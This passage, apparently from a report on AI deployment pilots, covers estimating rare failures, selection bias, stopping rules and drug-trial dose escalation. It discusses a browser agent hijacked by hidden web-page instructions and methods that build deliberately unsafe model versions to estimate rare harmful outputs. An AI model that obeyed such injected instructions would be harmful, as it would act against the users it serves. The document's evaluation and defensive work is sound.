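| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

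The first row uses the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. The last row also assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Demonstrating a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

Online software can accumulate evidence much faster than cars can. At 60 million tasks a month, the browser agent would complete a billion in less than a year and a half. But it could reach that volume only after the wide release, so the evidence would come too late to inform the release decision.

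The mailing-list message *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects to Kalra and Paddock on the grounds that nobody builds a car without taking many precautions first, so test miles should add to confidence the developer already has. Such confidence can reduce the miles needed, but the number can still be large. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation for someone who starts out 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than a target of one death per 100 million miles. That person would still need 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that the car meets the target.

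### Confidence in a limited further period

Bishop and colleagues ask the more modest question of how much longer a system can run before the chance of an accident becomes too high. Their answer depends on how much the system has already run without an accident and on P, the developer's initial confidence that it will never cause one. The method assumes the worst case, a flaw rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon, so the developer doesn't have to estimate how often a flawed system would fail.

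If the future period is k times as long as the past one, the chance of getting through it safely is at least the lowest value of:

[P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)x]

Here x is the chance that a flawed system would have survived the past period. It can be anything from 0 to 1, and the developer uses the value that gives the worst result.

The company was 80% confident that the browser agent was sound, so if "sound" means that the agent never fails seriously, P is 0.8. After 600,000 clean tasks, the company can be about 90% confident that the next 1.8 million will be clean too. If it wants 95% confidence, it can have that for only about the next 510,000. At 60 million tasks a month, the agent would complete 1.8 million in less than a day, so this evidence can't justify a hundredfold expansion. With 2,000 users, the agent would take six weeks to complete them, and each clean week would extend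 the period the company can be confident about.

When a fleet is growing, its record of safe operation is enough evidence for a shorter period of calendar time. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a year of safe operation is enough evidence for five more years if the fleet stays the same size, but for only about a year and a half if it grows at a constant rate.

The argument assumes, among other things, that each use has the same chance of an accident, so neither the system nor the way people use it can change. That is plausible for a truck in a closed mine, but AI companies update their models often and attackers look for new tricks. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions that count safe operation from before an update, though some of these assume the update made the system better. A single accident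 also removes all the confidence the method provides, and Bishop and colleagues had not yet worked out how to rebuild it.

They also doubt that anyone can be very confident that a complex machine-learning system will never fail. A developer can instead start with confidence that the failure rate is below some very low limit. This change makes little difference over a short period, but over a long one it makes the method far too pessimistic, because the method treats the rate as equal to the limit even after a billion uses without a failure.

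The initial confidence may be wrong. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights and the other 10% have one in 100. The risk of an accident on a new model's first flight is then about one in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the 10%. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where assessments made before operation were badly wrong. If the browser company's evidence justified only 52% confidence at the start, the company could be 90% confident about the next 300,000 tasks instead of 1.8 million.

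### Near misses

A developer can learn more from the same number of tasks by also counting events that almost became failures. Suppose a safeguard stops the browser agent from following hidden instructions 57 times during the pilot, and laboratory tests suggest that the safeguard misses one attempt in 20. There were then probably about 60 attempts, and about three got through, or 5 per million tasks. The company can make this estimate even if nobody noticed the three failures.

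The estimate fails if the one-in-20 figure is wrong for real attacks, which it may well be. Bishop and colleagues regard the link between such warning signs and actual accidents as a major difficulty. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, but using that ratio to estimate a driverless car's deaths from its crashes could give too low a number, because a computer might be very good at avoiding minor collisions and still make as many fatal mistakes. Some failures, such as a leak that happens in a single step, also have no near misses.

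### Testing risky cases more often

The company could also test the dangerous situations far more often than they arise naturally, then adjust the results for how rare they are in normal use. Suppose 1% of tasks involve pages where strangers can post text, and the company runs 60,000 such tasks in the laboratory without a failure. The bound on the failure rate for these tasks is 50 per million. Because they make up only 1% of normal use, they can add at most about 0.5 failures per million to the overall rate. This is a tenth of the pilot's original bound, and it requires a tenth as many tasks.

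This calculation leaves out the other 99% of tasks, so it misses any danger that the company failed to foresee. It also depends on an accurate estimate of how many tasks include strangers' text. If the share is 3% rather than 1%, the limit is 1.5 per million instead of 0.5.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same request safely 9,999 times and harmfully once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it generated 10,000 sampled answers to each request.

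To avoid needing so many samples, they altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collected its answers and reweighted them:

Estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

For each answer xᵢ, h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not, p is its probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the unsafe model. If the unsafe model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

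Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, made failures common by reversing the effect of safety training on the model's word choices. They reversed it by more than its full amount, measured the resulting failure rate and extrapolated back to the safety-trained model. With about 1,000 labelled answers, they could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

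These methods can miss failures that the unsafe version doesn't produce. A comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which also extrapolates from a less safe model, gives an example. The unsafe model may say "numbskull" much more often than the original does, but "buffoon" no more often. If "buffoon" is the original model's usual insult, the extrapolation will greatly underestimate how often it insults people. Reichherzer and colleagues saw a related problem in their own tests, where reweighting worked best for short pieces of code that could fail in only one way but sometimes gave estimates that were far off for longer ones that could fail in several. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids using an unsafe model. It samples only from the original and devotes more of its samples to half-finished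 answers that seem to be heading for a failure, which works only if such answers can be recognised early.

Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Developers can therefore learn little about a whole product from even a perfect estimate for one request.

### Extrapolating from tested prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how models would behave on many more prompts than they tested. They measured each tested prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer. They often calculated this from the model's word probabilities, so they could measure very small values without waiting for a harmful answer to appear. They then looked at how the highest probability grew with the number of prompts.

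Suppose the most dangerous of 10 malicious pages hijacks the browser agent once in a billion visits, the worst of 100 pages once in a million, and the worst of 1,000 once in 10,000. The number of zeros falls from nine to six to four, shrinking by a third each time the number of pages grows tenfold. If this continues, the worst of 10,000 pages will succeed about once in 460 visits, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. The company could predict a serious problem before seeing any attack succeed.

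Jones and colleagues fitted such a trend to the ten highest probabilities in each test set. They tested it on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was too low 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a large error, but a developer can still use such a forecast to judge whether a failure will be very rare or happen every day.

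The forecasts depend on later prompts coming from the same mix as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their approach after seeing how the model responds, and they checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows mathematically that the method usually predicts too much risk, which is the safer mistake. The method can predict too little risk when the test set lacks a rare type of prompt that often causes failures. For example, if instructions hidden in images fool the agent half the time but none of the 1,000 malicious pages contained any, the forecast would not account for that risk.

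## Finding and correcting selection bias

Selection bias is the error that arises when a pilot's users, tasks or sites differ systematically from the target population, meaning the users, tasks and conditions of the later, wider deployment. A test set that contains no image attacks is one example. Running the pilot for longer doesn't reduce this error. If the pilot's users are all enthusiasts, collecting ten times as much data from them only gives a more precise estimate of how often the agent fails for enthusiasts.

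*Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) explains that a trial gives biased results when a site's chance of taking part is related to how well the programme works there. If the volunteers for the browser agent are younger than later customers, that difference biases the estimate only when age affects how often the agent fails.

### Seven ways a pilot can mislead

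| Cause | Usual effect on the estimated failure rate | Sign that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Keen or skilled users volunteer | Too low for everyday mistakes, but sometimes too high if they try to break the system | People who join after several reminders have a different failure rate from the first volunteers |
| Capable organisations become partners | Too low | Failures rise as less experienced partners join |
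| Managers pick uses likely to succeed | Too low | Uses that managers first rejected fail more often when someone tries them |
| Safeguards block the requests under study | Too low for the model without those safeguards | Failures jump when the developer loosens a filter |
| Privacy settings remove some users' data | Either way, but too low if people hide their most sensitive tasks | Users whose data is missing complain more often |
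| Attackers wait for wide release | Too low, often zero | Hired attackers succeed, but the pilot records hardly any attempts |
| Some effects appear only at scale | Too low | Failures per task rise as the number of users grows |

The direction of the bias is least certain for volunteers. Skilled people avoid many failures, which lowers the measured failure rate, but they may also enjoy trying to trick the system, as Anthropic's staff did with the office shop, which raises it. A developer can label the attempts to break the system and calculate a separate failure rate for ordinary tasks.

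The choice of partner organisations has biased medical evidence. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) describes two large trials in the 1990s of an operation on the carotid artery in the neck. Only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates could take part. The operation was fairly effective in the trials, and its use nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been better for some patients. A hospital that offers to pilot the browser agent may similarly have staff who are unusually good at catching a wrong order.

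Managers can bias a pilot without meaning to deceive anyone, because choosing a use that is likely to succeed is also considerate to the people it affects. The developer can ask them to record which uses they considered and why they rejected the ones they didn't choose.

Whether safeguards bias a pilot's results depends on what the developer wants to learn. If the wide release will have the same safeguards, the pilot correctly shows how the protected system works for the people in the pilot. It gives little evidence about what would happen if the developer later removed safeguards, for instance by letting Claude for Chrome use financial sites.

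Privacy settings affect who is included in replay as well as pilots, because OpenAI's simulations and WildChat both relied on people who had allowed the use of their chats. The developer usually receives complaints and refund requests from users regardless of their privacy settings, so it can use these to compare users who share their chats and users who don't.

### Attackers who wait and effects of scale

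Experts on AI risk have raised the last two problems in the table as objections to staged deployment. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures that developers could take. One was to start with a few applications and users and widen access as monitoring increases confidence in the model's safety. Many of those who commented thought this would help find risks early. But some argued that it could miss risks that emerge only at larger scale or with more varied users, and others that bad actors could wait for the full release. The comments also included a warning that a staged release could give false assurance if it missed a major risk.

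The survey prioritized eight measures, including outside audits before release and incident reporting, but not staged deployment. That ranking is weak evidence about how well staged deployment works, because the survey asked experts to imagine ideal conditions, in which the law required each measure, companies carried it out properly and a capable regulator checked them. Several experts pointed out how much depended on these assumptions.

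The survey may have a selection problem of its own. Only 25% of the 303 people invited completed it. People from industry made up 17.2% of those invited but 7.9% of those who answered (about six people). The survey therefore contains few views from people who have worked inside companies that release models.

A small pilot cannot show some effects of scale, however well the developer chooses its users. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three levels at which to evaluate a system: what it can produce, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. A pilot with 1,000 people can show whether they believe a chatbot's false claims. Whether millions of such claims would make people trust the news less also depends on things outside the pilot, such as fact-checkers.

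The browser agent could have a similar problem. If 1,000 agents look for cheap flights, airlines will probably ignore them, but if ten million do, airlines may redesign their websites to steer agents towards expensive tickets. Economists call a change in a programme's effect as it grows the "voltage effect". In *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (2024), Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues therefore treat every site as having two effects, one during the experiment and another after the expansion, so a pilot may not predict what will happen later even at the same site.

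A developer can sometimes study the effects of large-scale use by giving the agent to nearly all the customers of one small online shop. The shop would then have to adapt to agents, as large companies might after a wide release. This approach assumes that a small shop would respond as a large company does, and a flaw in the agent could affect the shop's whole business.

### How early energy-saving trials misled

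Nobody has measured how much selection bias there is across many AI pilots, but Allcott did so for a programme to save electricity. The company Opower sent households letters that compared their electricity use with that of 100 nearby homes of similar size and gave tips for using less. At each site, some households chosen at random received no letters, so researchers could measure the letters' effect reliably. By February 2013, 111 of these trials had covered 8.6 million households served by 58 electricity companies.

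The first ten sites had 508,000 households across the United States. Their letters reduced electricity use by about 1.7%. At the next 101 sites, the average reduction was only 1.26%.

Allcott tested whether standard corrections could have predicted the lower figure. One method gave more weight to households in the early trials that resembled the later ones, and predicted about 1.67%. Another adjusted for household characteristics with a linear formula, and predicted about 1.92%. For a nationwide programme, errors of this size would overstate first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million.

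The second correction moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Homes with electric heating had saved more in the early trials, and they were three times as common at the later sites, so the formula predicted larger savings there. It did not account for other differences that made savings smaller at the later sites. Across the 101 sites, predicted savings did not correlate with actual savings.

Some of those other differences were between the companies that joined early and those that joined late. Companies in richer, more environmentalist areas were more likely to join early, and their customers responded more. Investor-owned companies tended to wait until others had shown that the letters worked, and their customers responded less. Within a company's area, managers often started with the heaviest users of electricity, who had the most to save. Each new site at the same company saved about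 0.09 percentage points less than the one before.

Allcott found that measured differences between the electricity companies explained less than a third of the decline from earlier to later sites. Opower's founders had approached between 50 and 100 companies and worked with the first ten that agreed, so this pattern could arise without anyone manipulating the trials.

Repeating the trials at more sites did not quickly remove the selection bias. Until almost all 111 sites had joined, the average result from those that joined first was less accurate than the average from the same number of randomly chosen sites. Correcting for site characteristics was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites, and an AI developer that has run three pilots has far fewer than that.

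The benefit Opower measured shrank as its programme spread. An AI developer making the equivalent mistake would underestimate failures. An AI pilot may have more room for bias, because its users usually have to volunteer and the product may change before its release. Opower's letters were much the same everywhere, and households received them unless they opted out, which only about 0.6% did in the first year. The size of Opower's error can't be applied to AI, and the direction might differ too. Allcott notes that organisations willing to test new programmes may already have many similar ones, which would make a new programme look less useful than it would be elsewhere.

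### A worked correction

If the developer knows which groups are over-represented, it can correct for them by reweighting. Suppose 90% of the people in a pilot are experts and 10% are novices. In the first month, 1% of the experts and 6% of the novices have a serious failure. The overall failure rate is:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%

The developer expects only 30% of later users to be experts. If each group keeps the same failure rate, the rate after release will be three times as high:

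0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 6% = 4.5%

This is the same as counting each expert in the pilot as one third of a person and each novice as seven people. With 1,000 people in the pilot, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 200 people chosen in the right proportions. It depends mostly on the 100 novices, only six of whom had a failure. The novices' true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%, so the corrected rate could be from about 2% to 9%, even if the experts' rate is exactly 1%.

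The correction also assumes that novices who joined the pilot resemble novices who didn't. If the volunteers were unusually careful and other novices would fail 10% of the time, the failure rate after release would be 7.3%. The pilot data cannot show this because they include only novices who joined. The early Opower trials had much the same problem, since households with similar recorded characteristics responded differently at different sites.

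Reweighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the pilot. Suppose one in 1,000 later users will be an attacker, and the pilot had none. The weight for each attacker would be attackers' share of later users divided by their share of pilot users, or 0.001 / 0, which is undefined.

A cleverer formula wouldn't correct for a pilot that included no attackers. Suppose one agent resists every attacker, another obeys every attacker, and the two work equally well for everyone else. The pilot would produce the same data for both, so any calculation from the data would give the same answer. If a million users after release included 1,000 attackers, anywhere from 0 to 1,000 of them could succeed.

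Even if every attacker succeeded, the overall failure rate would rise only from 4.5% to about 4.6%. But each attacker might harm thousands of people, so the developer needs a separate failure rate estimate for attackers as well as an average for all users.

### Random invitations and quotas

A developer can prevent some selection bias by inviting a random sample of its customers. Suppose it invites 1,000 people and 300 accept at once, of whom 2% have a failure. Another 100 accept after reminders, of whom 6% have a failure. The failure rate among the 400 participants is 3%. If the 600 people who never accept are like those who needed reminders, the rate for everyone invited would be 4.8%.

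That assumption may be wrong, but the difference between early and late acceptances still suggests that 3% is too low. The main drawbacks are that following up with reluctant people takes time and that less enthusiastic users may send fewer useful reports. A random sample of current customers also leaves out the new customers the wide release will attract.

Organisations are harder to recruit at random because they can refuse. Allcott describes an evaluation of US job training whose organisers had hoped to choose training centres at random within 20 groups. They approached 200 centres, and 16 agreed.

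Quotas guarantee places for people who would otherwise be rare. If the developer in the worked example reserved 700 of its 1,000 places for novices, it would expect an uncorrected failure rate of 4.5%, with a plausible range of about 3.3% to 6%. It would also expect 45 people to have serious failures instead of 15. A more representative pilot can therefore cause more harm, which the developer has to include when it works out the pilot's net value.

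Quotas work only if the developer knows which characteristics matter and how common they will be among later users. Even then, they don't make the people within each group typical. Choosing at random within each group would help, but *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* points out that this works best for sites when there is data on every eligible one. The gain over simple random sampling can also be small. When Allcott sampled equal numbers of Opower sites from areas with high and low incomes and environmental concern, the error fell by only about 6.5%, and only with fewer than 14 sites.

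Sampling in two stages can cut the cost. *sitepickR* (Badillo-Goicoechea, Olsen and Stuart, 2022) is software that first chooses groups of sites, such as school districts, and then individual schools within them. A developer could similarly choose a few hospital groups and then several hospitals in each, so that it has fewer contracts to negotiate.

### Deliberately varied sites

With only two or three sites, a random choice may produce sites that are all alike, so researchers have developed ways to choose them deliberately. Egami and Lee's method, as described by Montiel Olea and colleagues, selects sites so that a weighted average of their characteristics resembles those of the places where the programme may go next. To prepare for a release to hospitals with 400 beds, a developer might run pilots in one with 200 beds and one with 600. This works if failures change steadily with size, but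 not if, say, the agent works well in hospitals with fewer than 500 beds and mixes up departments in larger ones.

Montiel Olea and colleagues prefer to rely on the single most similar pilot site. The developer estimates the largest plausible difference in results between each possible pilot site and each later site. It then matches each later site to its most similar pilot site, and chooses the pilot sites that minimize the sum of the differences across these matches.

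In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to release an agent to two teaching hospitals, five town hospitals and three rural clinics. It thinks failure rates could differ by up to 1 percentage point between sites of the same type, 2 points between town hospitals and rural clinics, 3 between teaching and town hospitals, and 5 between teaching hospitals and rural clinics.

| Pilot sites | Sum of largest plausible differences |
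|---|---|
| Teaching hospital | 2 × 1 + 5 × 3 + 3 × 5 = 32 |
| Town hospital | 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 17 |
| Rural clinic | 2 × 5 + 5 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 23 |
| Town hospital and teaching hospital | 2 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 13 |
| Town hospital and rural clinic | 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 14 |
| Teaching hospital and rural clinic | 2 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 15 |

If the developer can run only one pilot, it should choose a town hospital. If it can run two, it should add a teaching hospital. The calculation takes little effort, but someone has to supply the largest plausible differences, and for a new kind of agent these may be guesses. The method also treats a better result after expansion as no less plausible than a worse one, although a developer often has reason to expect safety results to be worse.

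In *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024) choose the sites whose results would most improve later decisions. They applied this method to a programme that helped migrant workers in South Asia send money home by phone. In an earlier experiment on one migration route in Bangladesh, the programme had increased these payments and reduced rural poverty. They had to choose a few of several hundred other routes for new experiments.

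The researchers calculated that the most useful routes to experiment on were fairly typical ones, where it was uncertain beforehand whether the programme would suit them. Experimenting on the routes with the best prospects, then assuming that the rest would do as well, could lead to worse decisions than running no new experiment. This is a strong argument against letting managers choose the AI uses most likely to succeed. The researchers learned almost nothing from one randomly chosen route, and each additional route added less than the one before.

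This approach requires detailed data from an earlier pilot and a model of how results at one site relate to those at others. If the model is wrong, the choice of sites may be poor. Gechter and colleagues reduced this risk by combining their economic model with a simpler assumption that similar sites have similar results.

The evidence is mixed on whether choosing sites carefully works better than choosing them at random. Careful selection did much better in calculations by Gechter and colleagues. But in one benchmark in *AExGym* (2024), which involved predicting whether a programme would help or harm at sites not yet studied, a standard method for choosing informative sites did worse than random selection. Before their first pilots, few AI developers will know which characteristics of a site predict failures. Until they know, choosing at random within a few broad groups of sites is probably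 better than relying on an elaborate formula.

### Hired attackers and blocked requests

A developer can pay people to attack the system in place of attackers who stay away. This lets it estimate a failure rate for the missing group, which reweighting could not do. If hired attackers succeed in 2% of their attempts and the developer expects 10,000 real attempts a month, it can plan for about 200 successes. The 10,000 is still a guess, because hiring attackers doesn't measure how often real ones will try.

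The 2% figure also holds only if real attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the testers. Paying testers for each success rather than by the hour makes this more plausible, but it costs more when the system is weak. Experts in the survey by Uuk and colleagues also warned that bounty programmes, which reward people for finding flaws, might teach participants how to get around safeguards.

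The developer can examine a small random sample of the requests that the safeguards block. It runs each one in a sealed copy of the system, with the safeguard off and no connection to real accounts, and trained reviewers judge the result. Suppose the safeguards blocked 2,000 of the browser agent's 600,000 tasks, and reviewers find that 30 of a sample of 200 would have caused serious harm. The developer can then estimate that about 300 of the 2,000 would have been seriously harmful, with a plausible range of roughly 200 to 400. The other 1,700 or so are mostly legitimate work that the safeguards prevented.

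The sample has to be random, because staff who pick the most alarming requests would overestimate the danger. The sealed copy also has to behave like the real system, which is harder to arrange for long tasks. Reviewers may have to read private or disturbing material, so the developer should keep the sample small, remove names and delete the results afterwards. The audit also can't cover requests that people never made because they expected a refusal.

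### Publishing every pilot

Selection can also happen after the pilots end, when a company decides which results to announce. The staff pilot of the browser agent, for example, had a 50% chance of revealing a serious flaw. If the company ran five such pilots of a flawed agent, with independent errors, there would be a 97% chance that at least one would miss the flaw. The company could then publish only that pilot's result.

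An outsider who starts with a 20% estimate of the chance of a flaw should lower it to about 12% after a clean result from a single pilot announced in advance. If the company could have picked its best result from five pilots, a clean result should lower the estimate only to about 19.5%, even if it was reported accurately.

The remedy is for the company to register each pilot before it starts, listing its users, uses and main measure of failure, and to publish the result whatever it is. This works only if the register is complete, so an outsider must be able to check it against the company's records. Publication can embarrass the company, help its competitors and show attackers where the system is weak. To reduce the risk from attackers, the company can report the number and severity of failures immediately and withhold the details of an attack until it has fixed the flaw.

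## Setting monitoring, expansion steps and stopping rules

A company that registers a pilot in advance can also commit to how it will respond to the results. A stopping rule is easier to agree on before launch than after a bad week, when customers are waiting and people may offer innocent explanations for the incidents. The company could set the following rules for the volunteer pilot of the browser agent, with 1,000 users and about 600,000 tasks in a month.

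| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Forecast | Web pages try to hijack the agent about 60 times and succeed 3 times |
| Logging | Every page the agent reads and every action it takes, kept for 90 days |
| Review | Reviewers from outside the product team read every alert and a random 1% of other tasks within a day |
| Near misses | Any harmful action that a safeguard, a user or luck prevented |
| Expansion | The number of users doubles after four weeks if no stopping rule has applied and the reviewers have no backlog |
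| Power to stop | Any reviewer can pause the agent at once, but only the head of safety can restart it |

The forecast should be a number. After a disastrous drug trial in 2006, the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) recommended that researchers estimate beforehand how many adverse reactions they expect at each dose. With such an estimate, a company can choose a sensible threshold for pausing. If it expects 3 successful hijackings and pauses at 8, it has about a 1% chance of pausing when the forecast is right and a 68% chance when the true rate is three times as high. Pausing at 5 would raise those chances to about 18% and 95%. An unnecessary pause in a small pilot costs little, so the lower threshold is probably better. (These figures assume that hijackings are independent. If one malicious page can catch many users,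 both thresholds will cause more pauses.)

Some events are bad enough that a single one should pause a deployment. The European Medicines Agency expects a first trial in healthy volunteers to stop dosing after one serious adverse reaction, or after two people in the same group have reactions that are severe but not serious in the regulatory sense. The reactions only have to be possibly related to the drug. An AI developer could likewise pause when its agent may have caused a loss, before establishing whether the agent or the user was responsible.

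The agency also wants each rule to specify whether the stop is temporary or final. Researchers may take longer than planned to review the data before raising the dose if their plan allows for it, but they need a formal amendment to take less time. A similar rule would let an AI company's staff slow an expansion on their own authority but not speed it up.

### Logging and its cost to privacy

Reviewers can't recognise some kinds of misuse from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Each attempt looks like an isolated failure unless someone can compare it with the others. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also span many requests.

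When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it therefore began to require that all prompts and outputs for its most capable class of models be kept for 30 days. The change affected business customers whose agreements had let them use Claude without Anthropic keeping their data. Anthropic said it would not train models on the data. By default none of its staff can read the conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

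These protections weren't enough for some customers. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use. If a logging rule drives away the organisations with the most sensitive work, the developer loses sales and also learns less about safety, because its records don't cover that work.

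Less than three months after the launch, Anthropic announced a compromise. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems still analyse a rolling window of activity, but they send alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention was still the default in November 2026, although eligible customers could temporarily use Fable models without it for internal applications.

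The new system removes much of the privacy problem, but Anthropic may no longer find out which alerts were real. A developer running a pilot this way could ask customers to report how many alerts they confirmed and dismissed, without sharing the conversations. The developer could then still estimate its false-alarm rate, though the estimate would depend on the customers' judgement and honesty.

Keeping records for only thirty days may also be too short for a pilot. If a volunteer finds out in the sixth week that the browser agent sent a private document to a stranger, the developer will need a record of what the agent read beforehand. Longer retention exposes more people to a leak, including people who appear in the volunteers' emails and never agreed to take part. The developer could limit this by keeping full records for a month and then only a list of the agent's actions, with names removed.

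### Dose escalation in drug trials

Doctors who give people a new drug for the first time also have to take steps of uncertain risk. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, explain the 3+3 design, which about 97% of early cancer trials published in 2007 and 2008 used. The doctors give three patients a low dose, one at a time and at least a week apart. They count how many have a "dose-limiting toxicity", a serious side effect that interferes with normal life and needs treatment. The count decides the next step:

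- If none of the three has one, the next three patients get a higher dose.
- If one has one, three more patients get the same dose. The trial moves to a higher dose only if none of these three has one.
- If two or more of the first three have one, or two or more of the six, the trial stops.

If each patient has a probability p of such a side effect, the chance of moving to a higher dose is:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵

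A dose that seriously harms a quarter of patients therefore passes 60% of the time, and one that harms half of them passes 17% of the time. Jaki and colleagues point out that researchers can learn very little from so few people. If one of three patients has a toxic reaction, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 90.6%. Cancer researchers have tolerated this partly because the patients usually have late-stage disease and other treatments have failed. The researchers are also looking for the highest dose with an acceptable risk, which may be a 25% chance of toxicity.

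An AI developer needs far more people at each step than a 3+3 test uses, because a system with a flaw that harms one user in 1,000 would pass that test more than 99.99% of the time. But the developer can still copy how the doctors plan. Before they treat anyone, they decide what they will do for each possible number of patients harmed.

The step sizes are also worth copying. A traditional schedule doubles the first dose, then raises it by 67%, 50%, 40%, and 33% for every step after that. The increases shrink because the doctors are getting closer to the dangerous range. A developer that increased its number of users by the same percentages would need 14 steps to grow a hundredfold. That is slow, but with a single hundredfold step, the developer would have no chance to notice problems that appear at ten times the original use before reaching a hundred times.

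Jaki and colleagues recommend replacing the 3+3 design with Bayesian methods, which use the results from all doses to estimate the risk at each one. They cite a comparison in which such methods gave the best dose to 55% of patients and the 3+3 design gave it to 35%. An AI developer can also combine evidence from several expansion steps, as long as it hasn't changed the model between them.

### Why first doses are spaced out

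On March 13, 2006, eight healthy men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat autoimmune diseases and a blood cancer. Six received the drug and two received a placebo. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that the dose was 500 times smaller than one that had been safe in animals.

*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) describes a trial in which staff started the infusions 10 minutes apart. Severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after an infusion, so the staff had treated nearly everyone before the first man could feel ill. Within 16 hours, all six men who had received the drug were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They all survived after intensive care.

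If the staff had waited two hours after giving the drug to the first man, they would probably have spared the other five. A day would have been safer, because his blood pressure might have taken more than four hours to fall. An outside laboratory analysed the blood samples eight hours after the infusions, too late to help the doctors as the men deteriorated. The interval between steps therefore has to allow time for a harm to appear and for someone to detect it.

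The drug's developer had foreseen this type of reaction, a sudden release of inflammatory proteins. But the Royal Statistical Society found that an expert had told the ethics committee the risk was "considered to be low", and the committee did not question a plan to dose eight men within two hours.

CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that an official inquiry recommended starting trials of such drugs with one person, then waiting. The European Medicines Agency now expects this for every new dose group, with researchers reviewing the first person's data before they treat the rest. An AI developer can similarly give a new permission to one test account, then to ten volunteers, then to the other 990. For the browser agent, the wait should be long enough for orders to arrive and for volunteers to complain about wrong ones.

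Some harms take longer to appear than any reasonable wait. Attarwala also describes fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. Doctors gave it to 43 patients for two or four weeks and saw no signs of liver damage. In the 13th week of a later trial, one patient's liver failed. The doctors took every patient off the drug, but seven more became severely ill and five of them died.

The stopping rule in that trial worked as intended but still took effect too late. The same could happen with a coding agent, because pausing it does not remove the faulty code it has already put into customers' systems. The developer should keep a list of where the agent's work went, so it can warn people or reverse the changes.

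Dose escalation fits AI poorly in other ways. A dose is one number, and doctors can usually assume that a higher dose is more toxic. An AI deployment varies in its users, tasks and permissions, which can't be combined on a single scale. Adding users may leave the risk to each one unchanged for months, until the product is popular enough to attract criminals. A successful attack on an AI system can also be repeated against every user within an hour, whereas one patient's reaction to a drug doesn't make other patients ill.

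### Trying only what the evidence suggests is safe

Engineers have a more mathematical method for taking steps when a bad choice could do damage. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced an algorithm called SafeOpt. It looks for the best setting of a system while trying to avoid any setting whose results would cross a safety limit. It works as follows:

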